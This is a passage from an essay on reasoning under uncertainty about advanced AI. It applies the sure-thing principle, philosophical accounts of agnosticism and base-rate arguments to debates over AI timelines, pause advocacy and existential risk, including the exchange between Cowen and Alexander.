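"Almost all paths end there" supports a prediction only if there is reason to think the actual path is typical. Physicists have such a reason for water molecules, and lottery operators ensure it by mixing the balls. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument could still work if AI developers don't pick minds at random. It would be enough if many different aims produced the same friendly behaviour during training but different behaviour once the AI had more power, because training would then give developers little control over which of those aims they got. How much control they have depends on training, so counting possible minds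 can't establish it. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster and denies only that disaster is close to inevitable.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, so Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently be agnostic about when anyone will build superhuman AI, or whether anyone will. They can't be agnostic about what that AI would aim for, because how likely their conclusion is depends on the answer.

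### Choosing without settling the question

The statistician Leonard Savage applied the same idea to decisions in 1954. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* quotes the story that inspired him. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and decides that he would. He reaches the same answer for the Republican. So he should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win. According to this sure-thing principle, if one option is better supposing that *p* is true, and also better supposing that *p* is false, one should choose it without waiting to find out about *p*.

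The principle is reliable as long as the choice doesn't affect whether *p* is true. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 100 points, counts the trouble of studying as a loss of 10, and would raise the chance of passing from 30% to 80% by studying. Studying is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 70 points on average, while not studying is worth only 30. Yet applying the principle would favor not studying, because it is 10 points better both if the student is going to pass (100 versus 90) and if the student is going to fail (0 versus −10).

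The student has gone wrong by treating the chance of passing as the same for both options. The expected value of an act *a* is

P(*p* if *a*) × value of *a* with *p* + P(not-*p* if *a*) × value of *a* with not-*p*.

If the probabilities of the two cases are the same for every act, an act with the higher value in each case must have the higher total, but this isn't guaranteed if the probabilities vary with the act. The businessman's reasoning holds because buying one property won't change the result of a presidential election. Beliefs don't raise this problem. Marta's opinion about whether she will get to the meeting, for instance, doesn't affect the strike.

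Arguments about AI policy can easily repeat the student's mistake. Laws passed now might delay advanced AI, but someone could overlook this and say that campaigning for them is a waste of effort either way, because new laws will be too late to help if advanced AI comes soon, and there is no hurry if it comes much later.

### The holiday experiment

People don't always follow the principle even when it applies. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a very cheap five-day Christmas holiday in Hawaii. *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (2008) reproduces the options, which were to buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the price open until the day after tomorrow. One group was to suppose that they had passed, another that they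 had failed, and a third that they didn't yet know but would find out before the extended offer ran out.

The holiday was bought by 54% of the students who had passed and 57% of those who had failed, but only 32% of those who didn't know their result. Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect. They suggested that students who pass have one good reason to go and students who fail have another, but those who don't know the result have no clear reason and are reluctant to think through each possibility.

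The percentages by themselves don't prove that anyone was irrational, because each group contained different people. If 54% would buy after passing and 57% after failing, the share who would buy in both cases could be as low as 11%. Everyone else would then have a good reason to pay $5 to wait, since the result would affect their choice. Only people who would buy either way and still pay to wait violate the sure-thing principle. Tversky and Shafir have some further evidence that there were such people. When they first made participants aware of what they would prefer given each outcome, the participants' choices followed the principle.

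A related experiment used a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, which participants could play twice. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists a version in which 69% would play again after winning and 57% after losing, but only 38% when they didn't know the first outcome.

Only one of these results has replicated well. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome of a 2021 replication by Ziano and colleagues as mixed. For the holiday choice, they found a somewhat larger effect than the original, 0.30 against 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no association between what people knew and what they chose. For the gamble, the effect fell from 0.26 to 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero.

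In the holiday experiment, at least some people seem to have held back from a conclusion they would have reached on either supposition. This is the opposite of the mistake critics usually allege, which is being confident when one should be agnostic. Considering each supposition separately helps in both cases.

### When only one branch supports the act

Many decisions that seem not to depend on an open question would fail Savage's test. Ord's mayor, who faces a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption, ought to prepare. But preparing would waste money if the volcano didn't erupt, so it isn't the better choice in both cases.

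The case for preparing comes from the stakes. Suppose preparations cost £1 million and would reduce the damage from an eruption from £100 million to £20 million. If the chance of an eruption is 20%, they save £16 million on average. They are worth the cost as long as the chance is above 1 in 80, or 1.25%. So the mayor can be agnostic about whether the chance is 5% or 50% and still be sure about what to do, although preparing would be wrong if the mayor knew there would be no eruption.

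Quirk argues similarly that we shouldn't build superintelligent AI, whether the chance that it would turn on us is 10%, 50% or 90%. This can be right, but it depends on how large the loss would be compared with the benefit. Suppose that building it brings a benefit *b* if things go well and a loss *L* if they don't. At a 10% risk, the expected benefit is 0.9*b* and the expected loss is 0.1*L*, so not building it is better only if *L* is more than nine times *b*. Anyone who thinks the loss is at least ten times as large as the benefit can leave the probability open anywhere in Quirk's range. People who expect AI to end most disease and poverty, and who think many people would die because of a delay, may not accept that ratio. At a risk of one in a thousand, the loss would have to be more than 999 times the benefit.

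### A pause on short and long timelines

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that people concerned about AI spend far too much time on timelines. Elmore says we have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, and that the right response is to campaign for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. In Elmore's view, a pause would be a good idea whether AI improves faster or more slowly than expected, and anyone who has to change strategy each time a new model comes out should look for a more robust one.

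Elmore also says the obsession leads people to abandon promising projects because they wouldn't peak until 2029, and then to spend months looking for quicker ones, which are usually worse. They forget that a project can do some good before its peak, and that AI may arrive later than their median date. But Elmore accepts that some policies depend more on timing than a pause does, and that a careful forecast can help people plan their own work or persuade others.

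To test the argument with the sure-thing principle, we need an open premise whose truth doesn't depend on whether there is a pause. "AGI would arrive by 2030 if nobody intervened" meets this condition. "AGI arrives by 2030" does not, because the purpose of a pause is to change whether AGI arrives by then.

If that is true, the case for a pause is at its strongest, provided that the risk is as high as Elmore believes and that a pause would reduce it. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2036, the case changes little, because governments would need time to negotiate and enforce a pause and could not count on knowing the date in advance. The argument therefore holds up under the kind of revision forecasters actually make. For example, when Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder more than a year earlier, he gave supporters and opponents of a pause little reason to change their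 minds.

If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2075, the case for a pause now looks much weaker. A pause would deprive people of decades of useful and fairly safe improvements, and governments might well have given it up before it was needed. Elmore could reply that nobody can rule out the earlier dates, and that a pause will be harder to achieve once AI companies have become more powerful. These are good replies, but they weigh early arrival against late arrival and don't show that a pause is right in both cases. The argument therefore needs a claim about timing, and Elmore makes a loose one with the phrase "too close".

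Within the range of dates that Elmore takes seriously, the disagreement is mostly about how large the risk is and whether a pause would reduce it. A person who thinks that advanced AI will very probably be safe will oppose a pause whether the AI arrives in 2030 or in 2036, and can be as uninterested in timelines as Elmore is. Because both can be firm without settling the date, a better forecast wouldn't bring them closer to agreement, and they would do better to discuss the risk and the effect of a pause.

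### Preparing for early and late arrival

Ord's advice in *Broad Timelines* is more sensitive to dates. He forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. He recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify. He also recommends continuing slower work that is useful only if there is time, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book.

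A hedge of this kind is usually not the best choice, whether the premise turns out to be true or false. Imagine a funder who can spend everything on quick projects, everything on slow ones, or half on each. Splitting the money does more than half as much good as specializing would, because the funder can pick the best few projects of each kind.

| Plan | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late | Average if each is 50% likely |
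|---|---|---|---|
| All quick projects | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| All slow projects | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Half and half | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Splitting the money is the best plan for any credence in early arrival between 30% and 70%, so a funder can choose it confidently without deciding whether early arrival is more likely than not. The sure-thing principle can't justify this choice, because splitting is only the second-best plan whether or not arrival is early.

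The best use of the next pound also depends on what everyone else is doing. Ord wants governments, civil society and academics to do more about early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on the AI transition may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, and that they neglect projects that take five years or more.

The book Ord considered writing shows how much the date of transformative AI can matter. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book would have no value in that case, its expected value falls by 20%, and it is worth writing only if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. For someone who gives early arrival a 50% chance, it would have to do twice as much good, and at 80%, five times. Ord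 thinks that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so the book may still be the best choice even if the forecast changes quite a lot. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

On the other side, he says that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so direct work in these areas may be especially valuable today. He says this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late. Also, a safety technique developed in a hurry may still be useful if AI turns out to be twenty years away, whereas a book that comes out after the crucial decisions can't affect them.

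Some of Ord's smaller recommendations come closer to holding either way. He warns against summing up a wide forecast as a single year, because if that year passes quietly, people will dismiss the forecaster and perhaps everyone associated with them. Giving a range protects against this if AI is late. If AI is early, a forecaster whose range included the early dates will still have warned people, though perhaps less vividly than with a sharp prediction. Ord's advice to spend less time on daily news about which company is ahead is less secure. If AI arrives in 2045, hardly any of that news will matter, but if it arrives in 2028, some of today's leading companies will probably build it.

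## The view that suspending judgment is not a middling probability

Marta says she has no idea whether her train will run. A friend who wants to check her confidence about the meeting with the total-probability rule has to assign a probability to the train running, and the obvious choice is about 0.5. Some philosophers think this misdescribes her, because suspending judgment is a different kind of state from having a credence. If they are right, putting 0.5 into the rule isn't enough to show that she is inconsistent, and a critic would need some other account of which beliefs an agnostic can hold.

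### An attitude of its own

Friedman argues by elimination that an agnostic about God has a view about whether God exists, though a roughly neutral one. Lacking a belief isn't enough to make someone agnostic, even if they have thought about the question. Holding back from believing isn't enough either, because someone who is terrified of spiders might refuse to form any belief about whether spiders see well simply because they can't bear to think about them.

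Friedman argues that being agnostic takes more than lacking a belief for a reason to do with the evidence. In Friedman's example, someone is agnostic about whether Martians exist because there is no way to find out. NASA then announces a test that can settle the matter but has not yet given a result. The person no longer has that reason but is still agnostic. Beliefs can also outlast the reasons for them. If I think I saw my neighbour take my newspaper at 8:15, and then learn that she was at work by 8:00, I ought to stop believing that she took it, but learning this doesn't by itself remove the belief. Friedman infers that an attitude of indecision, rather than the reason, must have made the person agnostic all along.

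This shows that agnosticism is an attitude rather than just the lack of a belief. It doesn't yet show that agnosticism differs from a middling credence, because a credence of 0.5 is also an attitude.

### Ina and the snowflakes

Friedman argues for that further claim in another 2013 paper, *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief*. Imagine that Ina has a drawing of a shape and has to say whether each of several snowflakes, collected from around the world, will match it. She knows what snow is but has no idea what shapes snowflakes take, how many shapes there are or how common each one is. She can reasonably suspend judgment about whether any given snowflake will match, and also about whether they all will, since for all she knows every snowflake has that shape.

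Suppose that suspending judgment means having a credence of 0.5, and that the matches are independent. Ina's credence that the first two snowflakes will both match is then 0.25. For four it is 0.0625, so she should be fairly confident that they won't all match. For fifty it is below one in a million billion. She should also be 0.9375 confident that at least one of the first four will match, although she seemed to have no idea about that either.

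A wider band only delays the problem. If any credence from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as suspended judgment, Ina could give each match a credence of 0.9, but her credence that they all match would still drop below 0.1 at the twenty-second snowflake. Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, accepts this argument and concludes that the band would have to include everything between 0 and 1. Since a person shouldn't believe a claim while suspending judgment about it, only complete certainty would then count as belief. That is hard to accept, because people believe that it is 5:26 in the afternoon without being willing to bet their lives on it for a penny. It would also mean that nobody could be more confident of one belief than another, although such differences are a main reason for talking about credences.

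However, the argument depends heavily on independence. If the matches are independent in Ina's own credences, learning that the first forty-nine snowflakes matched would leave her at 0.5 about the fiftieth. But someone who knew so little about snowflakes would surely begin to suspect that they are all alike. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.3 that all snowflakes have the same shape, and thinks this shape is as likely as not to be the one in the drawing. Then, however many snowflakes there are, her credence that they will all match can't fall below 0.15. Her credence that at least one will match can't rise above 0.85, so she can have middling credences throughout.

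Del Rio considers this worry for a similar example, an urn of red and blue marbles in unknown numbers. Nobody has told you whether one marble's colour is evidence about another's. Del Rio suggests that your state of mind should therefore include some probability assignments on which the colours are independent and others on which they aren't. This answers the worry, but only by giving up the idea that a single number can describe an agnostic's state of mind.

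A defender of single numbers could instead say that Ina's evidence allows each of her attitudes separately, but that the attitudes don't fit together. On this view, she should come to believe that fifty snowflakes won't all match. But nothing she knows seems to suggest that they won't, and it would be surprising if she could respond correctly to her evidence on every question and still be irrational.

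Friedman's second argument is against the view that any credence strictly between 0 and 1 can be suspended judgment. A table's exact length could take uncountably many values, more than even an endless list could contain. The rules of probability don't allow a credence above 0 for every value, so some must get exactly 0. Yet someone with no evidence about the table may surely suspend judgment about any of those lengths. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, replies that this argument confuses two kinds of ignorance. Philo has a ticket and no idea what it is for. Sophie has a ticket in a lottery that she knows has uncountably many tickets and one winner. Philo may plausibly suspend judgment about whether his ticket will win, but it is much less plausible that Sophie may, and the table resembles Sophie's lottery. Del Rio's reply doesn't address the snowflake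 argument, and del Rio agrees with Friedman that no account using single numbers works.

Part of the dispute may be about the word "agnostic". *Inquiry and permissible suspension* distinguishes suspending belief from being neutral. People may suspend belief when their evidence isn't strong enough to justify believing, even if it supports a fairly high credence. They are justifiably neutral only when the evidence on each side is equally weighty. Someone who says they are agnostic about whether today's methods can produce AGI might therefore still give it a probability of 0.8. They could then consistently be 0.75 confident of a conclusion that depends on those methods being sufficient, but a neutral person could not. Whether they are being inconsistent therefore depends on which sense of "agnostic" they mean.

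### What logic counts against

Rosa, in *Logical principles of agnosticism*, asks which combinations of belief and suspended judgment are in tension, without using credences. Write B*φ* for "the person believes *φ*" and S*φ* for "the person suspends judgment about *φ*". The symbols ⊨, ¬ and ∧ mean "entails", "not" and "and". R means that there is a reason for the person to be in the state that follows it, so R¬ means that there is a reason for them to avoid that state. Suspending judgment about a claim is the same as suspending judgment about its negation, so S*φ* and S¬*φ* are equivalent.

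It is tempting to say that people ought never to believe the premises of a valid argument while suspending judgment about its conclusion. Rosa rejects this rule as too strict. A conclusion may follow from my beliefs in a way too complicated for me to see, and suspending judgment about it is then exactly what I should do. Small doubts also accumulate, as they do for the author who believes each statement in a book but expects a mistake somewhere. Partway through the book, such an author will believe every statement so far but suspend judgment about whether they are all true. Rosa therefore proposes only a reason, which other considerations can outweigh:

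(A2) If *φ*₁, …, *φ*ₙ ⊨ *ψ*, then R¬(B*φ*₁ ∧ … ∧ B*φ*ₙ ∧ S*ψ*).

There is a reason not to believe all the premises while suspending judgment about what they entail. For example, if someone believes that there was a Big Bang, and that if there was one the universe had a beginning, they have a reason not to be agnostic about whether the universe had a beginning.

A companion principle deals with agnosticism about a premise:

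(A5) If *φ*₁, …, *φ*ₙ ⊨ *ψ*, then R¬(B*φ*₁ ∧ … ∧ B*φ*ₙ₋₁ ∧ S*φ*ₙ ∧ B¬*ψ*).

There is a reason not to combine belief in all but one of an argument's premises with suspended judgment about the last premise and rejection of the conclusion. Suppose Marta believes that she will be at the meeting if the train runs, and that she won't be at the meeting. These beliefs imply that the train won't run, so she shouldn't be undecided about whether it will. Rosa derives A5 from A2.

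1. Suppose that *φ*₁, …, *φ*ₙ entail *ψ*.
2. If *ψ* is false and all the premises except *φ*ₙ are true, then *φ*ₙ must be false. So *φ*₁, …, *φ*ₙ₋₁ and ¬*ψ* together entail ¬*φ*ₙ.
3. By A2, there is a reason against believing *φ*₁, …, *φ*ₙ₋₁ and ¬*ψ* while suspending judgment about ¬*φ*ₙ.
4. Suspending judgment about ¬*φ*ₙ is the same as suspending judgment about *φ*ₙ, which gives A5.

A5 applies only to people who reject the conclusion, so it doesn't rule out believing the conclusion while suspending judgment about one of the premises. Rosa also tests several stronger rules that might seem to forbid this or something similar, and finds a counterexample to each.

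| Tempting rule | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| If you suspend judgment about all the premises, don't believe the conclusion. | You don't know whether an object is red or whether it is green, but you know that it is one or the other. |
| If you suspend judgment about all the premises, suspend judgment about the conclusion. | Aneni may be in Zimbabwe and may be in Germany, but you know that she isn't in both. |
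| If you suspend judgment about the conclusion and believe all the premises but one, suspend judgment about that one. | You don't know whether Toby is an animal, and you believe that if Toby is a dog then Toby is an animal. You can still believe that Toby isn't a dog. |

The red and green case matters most here because it shows that a person can be agnostic about every premise of a valid argument and rightly believe its conclusion. "It is red" and "it is green" together entail "it is red or green", but the person believes this conclusion on other evidence, such as the word of someone who has seen the object, rather than because of the premises.

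When a conclusion *C* entails a premise *p*, A2 does give a reason against believing *C* while suspending judgment about *p*, written R¬(B*C* ∧ S*p*). For example, "An American company will build AGI by 2030" entails "someone will build AGI by 2030", so there is a reason against believing the first while suspending judgment about the second. This is the logical counterpart of the rule that a conclusion can't be more probable than a premise it needs.

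More often, *C* entails *p* only with the help of a background belief *k*, and the reason then counts against believing *C* and *k* while suspending judgment about *p*. Marta is in this position if she believes that she will be at the meeting and that only the train could get her there, but suspends judgment about the train.

### A clash without a culprit

In A2 and A5, the R covers the whole combination of attitudes. Philosophers call such a requirement wide-scope, meaning that certain attitudes clash but the requirement doesn't specify which of them to drop. A narrow-scope version might give anyone who suspends judgment about *p* a reason to stop believing *C*, but Rosa's principles don't support that.

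Rosa gives the example of a sceptic who suspends judgment about whether any objects exist outside the mind, but steers a bicycle around trees and goes back for lost keys. Such behaviour suggests a belief in trees and keys. The sceptic can resolve the conflict by giving up either that belief or the scepticism, and few people would recommend giving up the belief.

Marta can resolve the conflict if she stops being sure about the meeting, comes to believe that the train will run, or remembers that there is a coach. Similarly, a critic who shows that a forecaster's confidence in a conclusion conflicts with agnosticism about a premise has not shown that the forecaster is overconfident. The forecaster may have good evidence for the premise and be understating it out of modesty. To show that the confidence is the mistake, the critic has to argue about the evidence.

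### What both frameworks require

A probabilistic account can also produce rules for agnostics. One such rule might be that people should believe a claim when their credence in it is above 0.9, disbelieve it when their credence is below 0.1, and suspend judgment in between. A purely logical account instead treats a claim as open if neither it nor its negation follows from a person's beliefs.

The two accounts give different results when claims are combined. On the probabilistic account, a person with a credence of 0.92 in each of two independent claims believes both, but suspends judgment about their conjunction because their credence in it is only about 0.85. This is not permitted on the logical account, where anyone who believes two claims is committed to believing their conjunction. On that account, however, Ina may suspend judgment about all fifty snowflakes, while on the probabilistic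 account, given independence, she should believe that they won't all match.

They agree on a good deal else:

- People should suspend judgment about a claim exactly when they suspend judgment about its negation.
- They should not believe a claim while suspending judgment about it.
- If they suspend judgment about *p* and about *q*, and don't believe that at least one is false, they should suspend judgment about "*p* and *q*".
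- If they are certain that *C* can't be true without *p*, and suspend judgment about *p*, they should not believe *C*.

The third requirement doesn't settle the argument about Ina, because she satisfies it whether she disbelieves that all the snowflakes match or suspends judgment about it. The fourth bears directly on confident conclusions. On the logical account, believing *C* would commit the person to *p*, which they have left open. On the probabilistic account, their credence in *C* can't exceed their credence in *p*, which is at most 0.9. The requirement therefore applies to an agnostic even if suspended judgment isn't a number.

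Certainty about the link is essential, though. Suppose someone gives *p* a credence of 0.88, and thinks there is a 0.05 chance that *C* is true without *p* and no chance that *p* is true without *C*. Their credence in *C* is then 0.93. They suspend judgment about *p*, believe *C*, and are 0.95 confident that *C* isn't true without *p*. The probabilistic account allows this combination, but the logical account rules it out. As long as *C* is unlikely to be true without *p*, such cases arise only when the credence in *p* is close to 0.9.

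### Agnosticism as a range

Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a stranger with a bag of bizarre objects and asks how likely the next one is to be toothpaste. Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary. Elga prefers single numbers, as the title shows, but admits that a range is a natural answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a standard picture in which one probability function assigns a number to each claim a person has a view about. A set of such functions allows for ranges, because the functions can assign different numbers to the same claim.

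This makes it possible to be completely noncommittal about a premise and still calculate. The total-probability rule can be rearranged as

P(*C*) = P(*C* given not-*p*) + P(*p*) × [P(*C* given *p*) − P(*C* given not-*p*)].

As P(*p*) goes from 0 to 1, P(*C*) goes from P(*C* given not-*p*) to P(*C* given *p*). Suppose *p* is that AGI arrives by 2035. Someone might think the chance that more people will use AI at work in 2035 than today is 95% if AGI has arrived and 90% if it hasn't. They might also think the chance that software will do most of today's office work in 2035 is 95% if AGI has arrived but only 20% if it hasn't.

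| Range for AGI by 2035 | More people use AI at work | Software does most office work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.20 to 0.95 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.39 to 0.76 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.65 |

Someone completely agnostic about AGI can still be confident in the first prediction, but not in the second. Even the narrowest range in the table doesn't justify confidence in the second, because its probability reaches 0.9 only if AGI by 2035 is at least 93% likely.

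The calculation assumes fixed conditional credences. Suppose the chance that more people will use AI at work, given no AGI, could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. The overall range for that prediction then also starts at 0.6. Someone who says "I have no idea about AGI, but it makes little difference" therefore needs a definite view of what would happen without AGI.

Ranges also have problems, which del Rio illustrates with the urn. You may suspend judgment about whether all the marbles are blue, however many there are. Suppose your range for that claim started at 0.0001. If each marble independently had a 0.5 chance of being blue, the probability that all of them are blue would fall within the range for up to thirteen marbles, but below it for fourteen. To include this possibility for any number of marbles, the range has to extend down to 0. By the same reasoning, the range for "at least one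 marble is blue" has to extend up to 1.

Compare that claim with "the book on my desk will still be there in five minutes", which you believe with a credence of, say, 0.9999. You are obviously more confident about the book. The usual rule implies that you aren't, because it requires every function in your set to rank the book claim higher, and some of them give the blue marble more than 0.9999. Del Rio leaves open whether someone could devise a better rule for comparing ranges.

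### Ranges that never move

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen proposed representing agnosticism about a theory by a range from 0 up to some higher number. Rosa recounts an objection that Alan Hájek and Bradley Monton each made in 1998, which is that such an agnostic could never come to believe the theory, whatever evidence turned up. The reason lies in how people are supposed to learn. When they discover some evidence *E*, they should replace their old credence in *p* with their credence in *p* given *E*, which is

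P(*p* given *E*) = P(*E* given *p*) × P(*p*) ÷ P(*E*).

If P(*p*) is 0, it remains 0 after updating on evidence. Suppose the range is from 0 to 0.5, and the evidence is ten times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The upper end rises to 0.91, but the lower end stays at 0. More evidence brings the upper end closer to 1 without moving the lower end, so the range never lies wholly within the region of belief.

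Leaving out 0 doesn't help if the range still includes every number just above it. The same evidence would raise a credence of one in a million to about one in a hundred thousand, but it would also raise one in ten million to about one in a million, and so on, so the range would still extend down toward 0. A range from 0.05 to 0.95 would not have this problem, since two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise its lower end to 0.84. But Monton argued that a small positive lower limit has other problems, and del Rio's urn seems to require a range with no such limit.

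A range of probabilities from 0 to 1 is therefore a poor description of an agnostic's open mind about AGI. Someone with that range could never learn whether AGI was likely, but an agnostic would probably say that a few striking results could persuade them. Anyone who could be persuaded this way already rules out some of the numbers in the range.

### Using a theory without believing it

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen argued for constructive empiricism, the view that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is right about everything people can observe. On this view, a physicist can rely on a theory of quarks every day to predict detector readings while remaining agnostic about whether quarks exist.

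Being agnostic about the theory while believing its predictions is coherent by any of the standards above. The predictions can be much more probable than the theory, because they follow from it but don't entail it. A2 is a warning against the reverse, which is believing the theory while being agnostic about its predictions.

But coherence doesn't give the physicist any reason to expect the predictions to come true. If the theory were their only support, an agnostic about it would have no grounds for confidence in them. The physicist needs other evidence, most obviously the theory's record. For example, sailors can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. Sailors today don't have to believe in the sphere, because centuries of successful voyages support the method directly.

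Scientific realists reply that a long run of accurate predictions would be a miracle if the theory behind them weren't at least roughly true. If so, the record that supports the predictions also supports the theory, and the physicist should be less agnostic about quarks. Van Fraassen answers that the theories still in use have good records because scientists discard the ones that fail. That explains their past success, but it doesn't by itself explain why they should go on working.

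A track record is also most useful for predictions like those it is based on. The sphere of stars is no help in planning a flight to Mars, because it doesn't represent distances. Someone can extend the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI completes by another six months without believing any theory of why it has held. But they would need a reason to think the trend is informative about a superintelligent AI before using it to predict what such a system would do, and its past accuracy on coding tasks doesn't provide one.

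## What follows from having no idea

Superhuman AI has no track record, and people who say they have no idea what it will do sometimes treat their ignorance as a reason to expect one outcome over another. Critics accuse Tyler Cowen of this, but his argument is longer and better than the accusation suggests.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Cowen set out the argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Most Americans alive today, he writes, have spent their lives in a bubble outside history, with their country dominant and no really radical change in technology. He expects AI to bring such a change. He compares it to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also helped bring on the Wars of Religion and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's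 day had any real idea that the press would have these effects, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow. Even so, Cowen holds that anyone replaying history would keep the press.

Cowen concludes that people can forecast the short-term effects of such technologies, if imperfectly, but not the medium-term or long-term ones. When someone predicts that AI will wipe out humanity, he recommends responding with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, rather than arguing on that person's terms.

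He also explains why intelligent people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from scratch. Destruction is easier than creation and much easier to describe, and the detail they accumulate gives them an "illusion of predictability". Someone in 1450 who tried to imagine a world of cheap books could easily have pictured heresy, riots and war, but hardly scientific journals or patent law, which grew out of countless adjustments that no one planned.

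Cowen then imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the calm period is ending anyway. A society that rejects AI will still face upheaval and may get nothing in return. If it goes ahead, it gets more intelligence, help with other dangers and, in America's case, perhaps longer dominance. Cowen doesn't oppose safety work, and has funded some research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend.

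### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander calls the step from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He says people made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive, and then AI improved faster than most of them expected. He considers and rejects three arguments that could connect Cowen's premise to a reassuring conclusion.

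One candidate appeals to a base rate, how often something happens in a relevant class of cases. Things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep our estimate of the risk very low. Alexander imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but we wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless. No such ship has ever come before, so there is no base rate for what they do, and Alexander thinks the same is true of AI that surpasses people.

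People on opposite sides of an argument can each find a base rate that favors their view. Alexander suggests that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. A more intelligent species has also arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo habilis* did from *Australopithecus*. Alexander says the new species wiped out the old one every time, which gives a rate of about 100%. Users of the LessWrong forum call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

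Both figures are less reliable than they look. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* cases as (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). With no disasters in a hundred inventions, it gives a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%, that the next one kills everyone, which most people would find alarming. But survivors will always find a clean record, however lucky they have been, because nobody would be left to count an invention that killed everyone. With twelve replacements in twelve cases, the formula gives 13 in 14, or 93%. But none of those ancestors designed its successor, and in some cases one population may have slowly changed into another rather than been replaced by it.

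Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers another class, popular predictions that technology is about to destroy civilization. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming have all inspired such predictions, and civilization is still here. Their failure so far is a good reason to ask why these fears spread so easily, but weak evidence that any of the dangers was small. If each of the four had had an independent 10% chance of destroying civilization, we would still have had a 66% chance of escaping them all. The essay accepts that each prediction's reasoning needs a separate assessment.

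The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no reference class is close enough to give a reliable probability of human extinction by AI. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they arrange forecasts by how closely the event resembles past ones, starting with coin tosses. Car insurers might get estimates that differ by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is good enough for their business. A Greek exit from the euro is harder to forecast, because it could count as a failed negotiation or as a forced change of currency. Extinction by AI is harder still, and they think neither the industrial revolution nor past animal extinctions can help predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly criticizing AI safety advocates who give alarming figures,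 but if they are right, a reassuring figure based on past inventions is no better supported.

Another argument for Cowen's conclusion is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander responds by returning to the starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago. By listing more kinds of harmless visitors, we could make the chance that they kill us as small as we liked. This works only because we divide the harmless outcomes finely and treat death as a single outcome. We could just as easily divide it into death by infection, by bombardment or by an accident with the ship's engines. Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but "AI kills everyone" and "AI turns out fine" each cover many scenarios.

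The remaining candidate is a rule that if nobody can prove a danger, we must put its chance at zero. Early in the Covid pandemic, by Alexander's account, doctors found no studies of whether the new virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't. Absence of evidence can justify a low estimate when there is a good base rate. For example, an untested drug probably won't cure cancer, because most things don't.

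Cowen's later remarks are closer to a claim about the burden of proof. According to the episode description he reproduces in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argues that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to restrict freedom because of a risk that is far from certain. It may be sensible to ask people who want restrictions to justify them, but failing to meet that burden doesn't show that the risk is improbable, just as a jury can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty. An argument can also fall short of proof and still give some support to its conclusion. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, argued in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023) that a formal model would shed little light on the risk. He wanted only to show that AI that seeks power against people's wishes is a credible hypothesis, which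 would be enough to make it worth investigating.

### What Cowen's defenders can answer

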